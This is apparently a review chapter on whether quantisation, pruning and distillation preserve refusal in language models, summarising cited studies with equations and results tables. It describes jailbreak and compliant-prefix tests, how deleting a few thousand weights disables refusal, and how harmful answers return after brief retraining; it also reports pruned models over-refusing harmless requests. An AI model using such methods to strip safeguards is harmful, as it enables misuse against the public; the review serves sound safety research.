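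None of these experiments shows that filtering permanently removes a protective ability. Some show that it makes safe behaviour harder to train or easier to undo, while Rathi and Radford's shows that it can do the opposite. Most of the experiments gave each model a fixed amount of safety training, so we don't know whether more would have closed the gaps. Researchers could test this by counting how many refusal examples filtered and unfiltered models need to reach the same refusal rate, then checking whether refusal lasts equally well in both.

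## Does a quantised model still refuse what the original refused?

A quantised model usually refuses most of the requests the original refused, but developers can't rely on this at 4 bits. Some 4-bit copies have stopped refusing most of those requests, while others refuse more often than the original. Changes at 8 bits have mostly been small. The evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, most of them with fewer than 5 billion.

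### Rounding in groups

Four bits can encode only sixteen different values. Quantisation methods therefore divide the weights into small groups, often of 32, 64 or 128, and give each group its own sixteen allowed values. In plain rounding, these values are evenly spaced from the smallest weight in the group to the largest. (Some methods centre them on zero instead, as in the earlier example of unlearning.) The distance between neighbouring values, called the scale, is

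s = (w_max − w_min) / 15

Each weight w becomes the nearest allowed value, Q(w), with a rounding error of

E = Q(w) − w

The error is at most s/2 in either direction.

For example, suppose the weights in a group run from −0.6 to 0.9. The scale is 1.5/15 = 0.1, so the allowed values are −0.6, −0.5 and so on up to 0.9. A weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3, an error of −0.04. A weight of 0.08 becomes 0.1, an error of +0.02. A weight of −0.17 becomes −0.2, an error of −0.03.

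The file stores a number from 0 to 15 for each weight, plus the scale and lowest value for each group. If those two values take 16 bits each, they add half a bit per weight in a group of 64, so a "4-bit" model uses 4.5 bits per weight. Groups of 32 raise this to 5 bits, but an unusually large weight then makes the rounding coarser for fewer other weights. If the largest weight in the example were 2.4 instead of 0.9, the scale would double to 0.2, and the weight of 0.08 would be rounded to 0.

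Plain rounding treats each weight separately, but a network multiplies many weights by their inputs and adds up the results. The error in the output is therefore the sum of each weight's rounding error multiplied by its input. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods, run sample text through the model to measure typical inputs, then use these measurements to keep the outputs closer to the original model's than plain rounding would.

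GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining ones to compensate for the errors so far. Suppose two weights, 0.34 and 0.33, always receive the same input. Plain rounding turns both into 0.3, so their sum falls from 0.67 to 0.6. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.3, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.37 to 0.4. The sum is now 0.7, which is closer to the original, although the second weight is further from its original value than it would be with plain rounding.

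AWQ reduces the error in weights that tend to receive large inputs. It multiplies these weights by a constant before rounding and divides their inputs by the same constant. If the constant is 2 and weights are rounded to the nearest tenth, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.68 and rounds to 0.7. Its input is halved, so it acts like a weight of 0.35, and the error is 0.01 instead of 0.04.

Both methods are designed to preserve what the model does with the sample text. If that text contains few harmful requests, they give little weight to errors that affect only refusal.

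### Good text, fewer refusals

Developers often check a quantised model's general quality and assume that its safety has survived too. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on six models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. The study covered 45 quantised copies and six baselines. Most of the copies were GGUF files, the format used by llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. The other eleven used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits.

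Kadadekar looked for copies whose refusal rate had fallen by at least 10 points while their text quality had fallen by no more than 2, and found nine. The quality score measures how closely a model's answers to ordinary tasks match reference answers. The table gives the changes in points.

| Model | Format | Text quality | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
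| Llama 3.2 1B | 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies are in this table. Both copies of another model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as safety, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. By an AI judge's labels, refusal rates changed by no more than 2.7 points in any 4-bit or 5-bit GGUF copy, although one of the six 4-bit copies failed the study's wider safety checks. Bits per weight therefore can't explain the large losses with AWQ and GPTQ. Some of the difference could come from the software, because Kadadekar ran the GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ copies in different programs.

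Kadadekar also compared several measures of quality with several measures of safety across each model's quantised copies. For all 36 pairs of measures, safety rose with quality in some models and fell in others. With only six models, this is weak evidence against a relationship in any one pair, since two unrelated measures would show the same direction of relationship in all six only about once in 32 times. But the results give developers no reason to use a quality measure in place of a safety test.

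The way a model words its refusals may be a better warning sign. Copies that refused less also tended to open their remaining refusals in more varied ways. Kadadekar combined four measures of this drift into a quick screen, which flagged all nine copies in the table and a borderline tenth, and classed 23 of the other 35 as low risk. However, Kadadekar chose the measures and thresholds using the same data, so the screen may do worse on other models.

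### Changes in opposite directions

Refusal can also rise after quantisation. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantised copies. The 8-bit copies served as a control because they predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals.

In one test, the models received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. This measures how easily a model continues a compliant answer once it has begun. An AI judge labelled 18.0% of Qwen2.5-3B's continuations harmful at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits.

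The second test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around refusal, and let the models begin their own answers. Kaya had set these prompts aside after finding a possible effect on 200 others. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. On 54 prompts, only the original complied, and on 13, only the 4-bit copy did. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a million times. The 8-bit copy's compliance did not change significantly.

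Qwen2.5-3B did not change significantly in the second test, nor Llama-3.2-3B in the first. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either.

The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 15.2% of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks in an existing test collection, while the original refused 9.5%. Both refused plain, harmless requests about equally often. The copy therefore seems to have become more wary of the jailbreak style rather than better at recognising harm. Kaya did not register this comparison in advance or correct it for the number of tests, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

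### The size of the error and its pattern

These changes have two possible explanations. Refusal might be so fragile that any disturbance as large as the rounding errors pushes a given model in the same direction, or the direction might depend on the particular errors that rounding makes. In plain 4-bit rounding, those errors amounted to about 9% of the overall size of the weights in a typical layer.

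To distinguish the explanations, Kaya made versions of the models with artificial errors. In the earlier example, rounding lowers a weight from 0.34 to 0.30. Reversing that error gives 0.38, halving it gives 0.32, and doubling it gives 0.26. Kaya applied each of these changes to every quantised weight in the model. Three other versions shuffled the real errors among the weights in each group, and three more replaced them with random noise of the same overall size.

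The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often Qwen2.5-3B gives harmful answers when the start of the answer is already written for it, and in how often Llama-3.2-3B complies with jailbreak prompts.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
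| Shuffled or random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Shuffled or random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |

On average, the shuffled and random errors hardly moved either model, and the reversed error's effect was in the opposite direction to that of real rounding. If the size of the disturbance determined the direction of the change, the shuffled and random errors should have moved each model the same way real rounding did. The results therefore support the second explanation.

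A simple approximation explains this pattern. Let C be the compliance rate, W the original weights and E the rounding errors. If C changes smoothly with the weights, then for a multiple a of the error

C(W + aE) ≈ C(W) + a (g · E)

Here g gives the rate at which compliance changes as each weight increases, and g · E is the sum of these rates, each multiplied by the error in its weight. The change in compliance is therefore proportional to the error, and reversing the sign of the error reverses the change. If the errors are random, the positive and negative products tend to cancel, but rarely completely.

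Some of the artificial errors had large effects on Llama-3.2-3B. One shuffled version complied 7.3 points less often, and one version with random noise complied 6.5 points more often. Random disturbances can therefore change refusal considerably, without favouring one direction. The evidence also has gaps. Neither reversed error had a significant effect by itself, though both differed clearly from real rounding. The three shuffled versions of Llama-3.2-3B averaged about half the change from real rounding, so part of that change may come from something the shuffling preserved.

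Adding half the quantisation error to Llama-3.2-3B barely affected how well it predicted text, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. A developer who checked only text prediction would probably have missed this change.

Different 4-bit formats make different errors, so by this account they should affect refusal differently. Kaya found that they do.

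| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | excluded | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| 4-bit GGUF (Q4_K_M) | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

MXFP4 spaces its allowed values unevenly, with more of them near zero. It harmed text prediction more than the other methods did in every model, but left Qwen2.5-3B's harmful answers almost unchanged. GPTQ is missing for that model because the quantised copy no longer worked properly. The GGUF copies changed neither model significantly. Extra bits can't explain this for Qwen2.5-3B, because plain rounding in groups of 32 also uses 5 bits per weight, and it raised the model's harmful answers by 4.1 points.

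Comparing the errors in two quantised copies doesn't always show whether they will behave similarly. MXFP4 and plain rounding produced errors with almost nothing in common, yet both made Llama-3.2-3B comply less. Kaya found no measurement that predicts which copies will change, and recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and comparing each 4-bit copy with its original.

### Why studies disagree

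Early results were fairly reassuring. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) assessed eight aspects of trustworthiness in compressed models. Abbas, Zia and Windridge summarise that paper as finding moderate quantisation largely benign, in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026). Later studies have been less consistent. Kaya cites a study of 66 quantised models in which no method was consistently the safest.

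Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of model and format. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B had a refusal rate 68 percentage points below the baseline. Abbas and colleagues rounded a model of the same name and size to 4 bits with another method, NF4. Its refusal rate on requests from the same collection, AdvBench, changed by only 0.4 points. In their study of eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, refusal fell significantly in four and rose significantly in none. The largest fall was 18.5 points.

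Another problem is that individual answers change easily. A model usually writes its answer one token at a time, and a tiny numerical difference can change an early token and therefore everything after it. In Kaya's first test, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit answers were identical to the original model's, depending on the model. The judge labelled 3% to 10% of the 8-bit answers differently from the originals, but about as many changed in one direction as in the other, so the overall rate stayed nearly the same. When Kaya let the original models choose tokens at random, as models usually do, two runs of the same model disagreed on 15% to 19% of requests, almost as often as the original and its 4-bit copy did.

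A study that counts only lost refusals will therefore find damage in almost any quantised model. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave six models the same 100 harmful requests and concluded that compression systematically weakens their safeguards. They report how many of each model's answers changed category and how many refusals it lost; the difference is the number of refusals it gained. The table gives the results at 4 bits.

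| Model | Changed answers | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5 mini (3.8B) | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Altogether, the models lost 34 refusals and gained 46, so these figures don't show that quantisation made them refuse less. The net gain isn't evidence that they became safer either, because the test counted any answer containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal. The study also suggests that larger models resist these changes better, but its results are mixed. Llama 3.1 8B was more stable than Llama 3.2 1B, while Mistral 7B was much less stable than Gemma 2 2B.

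Even the order of the prompts can change individual results. Researchers often run prompts through a model in batches to save time. Abbas and colleagues used a common 8-bit method that also rounds the activations, and ran the same 520 requests in two different orders. For one model, 35 answers changed between refusal and non-refusal. Fifteen were refusals only in the first order and 20 only in the second, so the overall refusal rate barely changed. With their 4-bit method, which left the activations at 16 bits, reordering multiple-choice questions changed very little.

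The method of detecting refusals matters too. If π is the true refusal rate, the measured rate is

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

where s is the share of refusals that the detector recognises and 1 − c is the share of other answers that it mistakes for refusals. Abbas and colleagues point out that a detector whose errors stay the same can make a real change look smaller, but can't create one or reverse its direction. If its errors change after quantisation, it can do both.

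Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests both before and after quantisation, but words its refusals differently afterwards. Because of the new wording, a detector with no false positives catches 80% of the original model's refusals but only 70% of the quantised model's. The measured refusal rate falls from 48% to 42%, although the actual rate is still 60%.

Small details can cause such errors. Abbas and colleagues first used a common kind of detector that searched for 30 phrases in the first 200 characters of an answer. It missed one model family's refusals because they contained a curved apostrophe instead of a straight one, and it missed others that came after a long introduction. After correcting these faults, the researchers measured a fall in refusal of 4.7 percentage points at 4 bits, averaged over the eight models. They then used labels from two people to estimate what had happened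 to those 4.7 points:

- 2.6 points became harmful answers.
- 1.0 point became answers that were neither refusals nor harmful.
- 1.1 points were still refusals, which the detector had missed.

These estimates assume that, among answers with the same automatic labels, the same share was harmful before and after quantisation. If that share were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits than the researchers assumed, the rise in harmful answers would disappear. People labelled only 100 answers, which was too few to rule this out.

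Kadadekar's count of nine may also depend on how refusals were detected. The table of nine gives a loss of 13.6 points for a 3-bit GGUF copy, but the labels from the study's AI judge show no change above 8.2 points in any 3-bit copy. The 13.6-point figure seems to come from matching set phrases, and by the judge's labels this copy would not meet the 10-point threshold. The main result is less doubtful, because the judge's labels also show changes of up to 57 points with AWQ and 51 with GPTQ. Kadadekar also had a second AI model relabel 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the judge's on 89.9% of them, and none of the nine copies changed category.

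AI judges and people can also differ. In Kaya's first test, the judge rated about 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers harmful, while Kaya's own labels implied about 38%. Most answers stopped at the 128-token limit, many just as the model began to comply. Kaya counted those answers as harmful, but the judge usually did so only if the harmful content itself appeared. At 4 bits, the harmful share rose by 6.2 percentage points according to the judge and by 19.4 according to Kaya's labels (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 33.4).

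The way a model is prompted can also hide a change in refusals. The quantised Llama-3.2-3B complied less with jailbreak prompts than the original when it began its own answers, but the difference disappeared when Kaya began the answers to the same prompts with a generic compliant opening. Other tests leave little room for change because the original model already refuses almost everything. One model that Abbas and colleagues tested refused 99.8% of the harmful requests at full precision, so the test could hardly have shown an increase in refusals.

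### What happens to the refusal direction

The internal activity most closely linked to refusal seems to survive quantisation, even in copies that refuse much less. Researchers find it by averaging a model's activations on harmful requests and subtracting the average on harmless ones:

r = mean(activations on harmful requests) − mean(activations on harmless requests)

This refusal direction matters because changing a model's activations along it can change whether the model refuses. To see whether it survives, researchers calculate it again after quantisation, as r′, and compare the two:

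cosine = (r · r′) / (‖r‖ ‖r′‖)

A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Kadadekar found values above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, including those that had lost more than half their refusals. So the direction had turned by less than about 14 degrees, and the size of the turn did not distinguish the dangerous copies from the others.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025) had already measured the same thing in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* and, according to Kaya, found cosines above 0.99. But both of their quantisation methods, including AWQ, used 8 bits, so the result is weak evidence about 4-bit models.

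A model may stop refusing even if quantisation leaves its refusal direction almost unchanged, because quantisation can also move the model's activations along that direction, so that a harmful request produces a weaker signal. Kaya found some evidence of this. In Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit rounding moved the activations away from refusal, and larger rounding errors moved them further. In Llama-3.2-3B, it moved them slightly towards refusal. Reversing the error reversed the movement in both models.

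But how far the activations moved did not reliably predict behaviour. Random noise moved Qwen2.5-3B's activations almost as far as rounding did, but harmful answers did not rise significantly. Rounding moved them even further on jailbreak prompts, yet the model's compliance with those prompts did not change significantly. Compression at run time can disturb this signal too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that rounding a model's stored working data to 3 bits caused about eight times as much error along the refusal direction in one 7-billion-parameter model as in another.

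Kadadekar also looked at individual neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. These neurons had about 1.4 times as much rounding error as the others. This was equally true of copies that kept refusing and copies that stopped, so the extra error doesn't explain why only some stopped.

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) studied whether models still recognise danger before they begin to answer. They translated each model's activations into the words it was closest to producing, then counted the words related to danger, illegality and refusal. Their score is the probability that a harmful request produces more of these words than a harmless request with alarming wording. A score of 0.5 means the word count is no better than chance at telling the two apart.

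Four of the six models scored about 0.97 or higher at full precision, and 4-bit rounding changed these scores by less than 0.01. The largest drop was in Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.895 to about 0.854. Even so, its refusal rate rose slightly, from 38.3% to 40.3%, and the share of its answers that an automatic grader labelled harmful fell from 20.4% to 18.8%. Rounding to 8 bits barely changed any model's score.

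These results suggest that when a quantised model refuses less, rounding has usually disrupted its refusals without removing what it needs to recognise a harmful request. Kaya's experiments support this, because reversing the rounding error tended to make models refuse more, which shouldn't happen if rounding had simply erased the ability to refuse. Someone who has only the 4-bit copy may still be unable to reverse the loss.

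The evidence for disruption is indirect, though, because a model may distinguish harmful from harmless requests without using that distinction to decide whether to refuse. None of these measurements shows how much training a quantised copy would need to refuse as the original did, which would be a more direct test of what the copy has kept.

Rounding may also partly undo a deliberate attempt to remove refusal. One model that Prosvirnin and colleagues tested was a version of Qwen3-4B edited to stop it refusing. Rounding it to 4 bits raised its danger-recognition score from 0.593 to about 0.679. The researchers suggest that rounding erased part of the edit, much as it can bring back unlearned knowledge. The model's behaviour changed little, however. Harmful answers fell from 90.4% to 87.5%, and it still refused none of the harmful requests.

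## Does pruning remove protective behaviour, dangerous behaviour, or both?

Pruning can weaken both protective and dangerous behaviour. Models that developers prune only to save memory often refuse fewer harmful requests, although heavy pruning can also leave a model unable to write a coherent harmful answer. Researchers have also used pruning to target dangerous behaviour, and sharply reduced harmful answers by deleting very few weights. But when one team retrained its pruned models on 30 harmful examples, much of the dangerous behaviour came back.

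### How pruning methods choose weights

The simplest rule deletes the weights closest to zero, because a small weight usually adds little to a network's output. But a small weight with a large input can matter more than a large weight with a small one. Wanda, a common pruning method, takes this into account. Like GPTQ and AWQ, it measures typical inputs on sample text, then gives each weight the score

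S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖x_j‖

where W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i, and ‖x_j‖ measures the size of that input across the sample. Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores.

Suppose an output adds up four weighted inputs, and a developer wants to delete half of the weights.

| Weight | Typical input | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
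| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Pruning by size deletes the weights 0.3 and 0.1, while Wanda deletes 0.8 and 0.1. Deleting the 0.3 weight typically changes the output by 0.6, compared with 0.16 for the 0.8 weight. Wanda therefore does less damage on text that resembles the sample.

Wanda may do more damage on text unlike its sample. Suppose the weight of 0.8 receives an input of 5 when a request is harmful and 0 otherwise, and only one token in 10,000 of the sample comes from a harmful request. The input's root-mean-square size is then 0.05, and the weight's score is 0.04, the lowest of the four. Wanda deletes the weight, which changes the output by 4 whenever someone makes a harmful request. Pruning by size would keep this weight but delete a small one that refusal depended on, because neither rule measures a weight's effect on safety.

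### Refusal lost by accident

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) tested the effect of deleting whole layers from several families of small language models. Before pruning, the models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts, depending on the family. Afterwards they refused between 29% and 51%.

A pruned model that refuses less isn't necessarily more dangerous, because pruning may also have ruined its answers. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*. They pruned LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, with Wanda. They then tested it on 420 harmful requests made through text, images or both, and an AI judge sorted the answers into three groups.

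| Weights removed | Coherent refusal | Incoherent answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

Elluru and colleagues describe a sharp transition between 30% and 50% pruning. Refusals fell by almost 10 percentage points, but harmful answers also fell by 8 points because the model increasingly wrote nonsense. Up to 30%, harmful answers rose by only 3.4 points, which could be chance in a test of this size. The unpruned model also complied with most of the requests, so the experiment can't show how pruning affects a model that refuses reliably.

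Li and colleagues, who counted lost refusals in six quantised models, also pruned the same models by weight magnitude. They conclude that pruning causes a collapse of safety, and report that models stopped refusing up to 14% of harmful prompts. As with quantisation, their figures show changes in both directions. With 20% of the weights removed, the six models together lost 44 refusals and gained 40, out of 600 answers. With 10% removed, they lost 28 and gained 35. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, changed most, losing 14 refusals and gaining 10 with 20% removed. These figures are evidence that light pruning makes individual refusals unstable, but not that it makes models refuse less overall.

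### Whether refusal depends on a few weights

If a small set of weights carries refusal, pruning could destroy refusal while leaving the rest of the model almost untouched. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the usual source for this claim. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier study found that the region contributing to safety made up less than 3% of the weights.

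Elluru and colleagues' result seems to contradict this. They looked for the parts of LLaVA that refusal depended on by giving the model a harmful request, replacing one component's activations with those from a matching harmless request, and measuring how much this changed the balance between refusing and complying. They then pruned half the weights in the 30 most important components. The model refused 32.5% of the requests, compared with an average of 32.6% when they pruned 30 components chosen at random. When they pruned the 51 components they considered unimportant for safety, the model refused only 27.7% of the requests, and 12.6% of its answers were incoherent.

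The two results don't really conflict, because they concern sets of very different sizes. Elluru and colleagues' components are whole attention or feed-forward blocks, plus the part that passes image information to the language model. Thirty of them are more than a third of the 81 components, so this experiment involved far more than a few weights. The researchers also pruned only half the weights in each component, and the remaining half may have included the ones most important for refusal. If they drew the random groups from all 81 components, each group would have contained about 11 of the "critical" ones on average, which would make a difference between the critical and random groups harder to detect.

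Orgad and colleagues support the narrower claim that deleting a few well-chosen weights can disable refusal. They repeated Wei and colleagues' method and compared it with one that deletes about 2,600 times fewer weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate fell from 85% to 11% with the older method and to 6% with the newer one, yet the two sets of deleted weights overlapped by only 0.02%. Refusal therefore seems to be a process that can fail at several points, rather than something stored in one small set of weights, and damage at any of those points may be enough to disable it.

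Knowing where those points are can help protect them. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) identified the circuits that refusal relied on in Llama-2-7B-Chat and shielded them during pruning. At a pruning ratio of 30%, the model wrongly accepted 21.6% of prompts, compared with 35.3% under the same kind of pruning without the protection.

Training can also make refusal less concentrated. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually deleted safety-critical neurons during fine-tuning while training the model to refuse without them. They report that the resulting models withstood later pruning attacks much better. The number of weights refusal relies on may therefore depend on training, and could differ between models.

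### Aiming pruning at harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues also pruned in the opposite direction, deleting weights that help a model write harmful answers. They collected harmful requests and answers, then measured how unlikely the model found each answer with the loss L = −log p(answer | request). Each weight W received the score

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by approximately −I(W). For example, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.02 has a score of −0.01, so deleting it raises the loss by about 0.01 and makes the harmful answer slightly less likely. The researchers deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

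They needed to delete only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had essentially no effect.

Different kinds of harm shared much of the same mechanism. When the researchers chose which weights to prune using only examples of malware, the model also produced less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. They had removed examples that belonged to both the pruning and testing categories, so shared examples don't explain this.

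A pruned model might refuse more often but still be able to write harmful answers. To test whether pruning removed that ability, the researchers disabled refusal and began each answer for the model. They allowed accuracy on trivia questions to fall by no more than 5 percentage points. The table shows how far pruning reduced a harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1 and requires specific, relevant content.

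| Model | Score before pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.66 | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 12% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after training on example answers | 0.60 | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after training on preferences | 0.64 | 83% |

The effect therefore persisted without refusal in most of the models, but hardly at all in Mistral 7B, which had no explicit safety training. Orgad and colleagues suggest that safety training concentrates the weights critical for harmful answers into a small group that pruning can separate from the rest. The two OLMo snapshots fit this explanation, although they say a controlled experiment is needed to confirm it.

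These reductions probably overstate pruning's effect, because the researchers used the same requests to choose the best pruning settings and to measure the results. On a separate set of requests, with refusal disabled in the same way, pruning roughly halved Llama's score, from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46.

The pruned models kept most of their general abilities. Llama's accuracy on trivia fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on a set of reasoning and language tests fell from 63% to 58%. The larger side effect was excessive caution. The pruned Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%, and labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, also up from 2%. Both Qwen models still answered most of the finance questions, but often apologised first.

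Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, removed far more, about 3% of the parameters. They adapted Wanda to compare a weight's score on unsafe answers with its score on safe ones:

I = S_unsafe / (S_safe + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weight's size appears in both scores and nearly cancels, so the ratio mainly identifies weights whose inputs are larger during unsafe answers. Si and colleagues pruned the model a little at a time, recalculating the scores after each step. Removing 3% in a single pass cut the usefulness score of Mistral 7B from 8.07 to 2.70 out of 10, while the gradual method gave the results below.

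| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (7B) | 17.1% → 2.0% | 17.0% → 26.3% | 7.88 → 6.45 |

Pruning reduces usefulness by about a point or more in every model, which the paper calls minimal, and the pruned Mistral 7B refuses nearly half of the harmless requests. Much of the gain in safety may come from extra refusals, since Mistral 7B's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. Si and colleagues' main experiments don't disable refusal, so they can't show whether the model also became less able to write unsafe answers.

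### Relearning after pruning

Setting a weight to zero erases its old value, but the rest of the network may still encode what the model needs to behave as before. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) showed this in models trained to recognise names of people, places and organisations. After the researchers deleted neurons that represented important concepts, retraining restored the models' performance, and other neurons came to represent the lost concepts. Some of these neurons had already represented similar concepts.

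Orgad and colleagues tested whether their pruned models could relearn to give harmful answers by training them on 30 harmful examples and then giving them different requests. In the main text, they write that this training largely restored harmful answers, but in the appendix they call the recovery partial. After the same training, an AI judge typically rated the unpruned models' answers 9 out of 10 for usefulness to someone with bad intentions. More of the pruned models' answers than the unpruned models' scored between 1 and 4, often because they had the form of a harmful answer without the details that would make it work.

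Thirty examples are far too few to teach a model about malware, poisons and fraud from scratch, so most of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. By this test, pruning mainly suppressed the behaviour. The remaining gap could mean that pruning removed some knowledge, or only that the models needed more training. A comparison with an oracle model could help show which, but the study compared the pruned models only with the unpruned ones.

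Harmful answers can also return without further training. When a prompt contained 16 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, the pruned Llama scored 0.25 for harmfulness, no better than the unpruned model's 0.22. The pruned Qwen models' scores stayed close to zero even with 256 examples.

The method also failed to isolate factual knowledge. When the researchers tried to prune the weights behind answers to trivia questions, the model lost the facts and its ability to write harmful answers at about the same rate. Pruning may therefore be better suited to changing a model's tendencies than to removing dangerous facts, which a model seems to store in weights it also uses for many other things.

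Refusal that pruning removes by accident can also return. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* retrained a Qwen model after deleting some of its layers. The original had refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. With safety examples in the retraining data, 1 million tokens were enough to restore both rates. Without them, the model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and only 6% of harmless ones. The safety examples could have taught the model to refuse again, so this result doesn't show that refusal had survived in the pruned weights. A fairer test would include a similar model that had never learned to refuse.

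## What passes from teacher to student in distillation, and what stays behind?

A student that starts from random weights can learn from its teacher only what the teacher's outputs show during distillation, so capabilities that don't appear there tend to stay behind. A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher can also acquire traits that nobody can find by reading the training text. Most of the evidence that capabilities stay behind comes from models with 100 to 300 million parameters. The evidence that hidden traits transfer comes mainly from open models with about 2 to 14 billion parameters.

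### Probabilities and text

In one form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution for the next token. Lee and colleagues trained their models this way, with the oracle as the teacher. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's distribution and the teacher's. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the text so far is "My favourite animal is the".

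| Next word | Teacher (P) | Student (Q) | P · log₂(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.50 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| owl | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The divergence is the sum of the last column, 0.25 bits. Training raises the student's probability for "cat" and lowers it for "dog" until the two distributions match.

In the other main form, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it like any other text. If the teacher writes "cat", the student learns that "cat" came next, but not that "dog" and "owl" were equally likely alternatives. Over many samples, both forms have the same target, because the student's average error on the teacher's text is

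H(P) + D(P‖Q)

where H(P) is the teacher's own uncertainty (1.5 bits in the example), which the student can't change. But text conveys the distribution slowly. A rare word may never appear in the samples, as in model collapse, while the full distribution includes its probability every time.

The teacher's full probabilities can also pass on more than a developer intends. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such probabilities leaked knowledge absent from the student's own labels. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) cites a finding by Behrens and Zdeborová that distillation can pass on information about examples the teacher had memorised and the student never saw.

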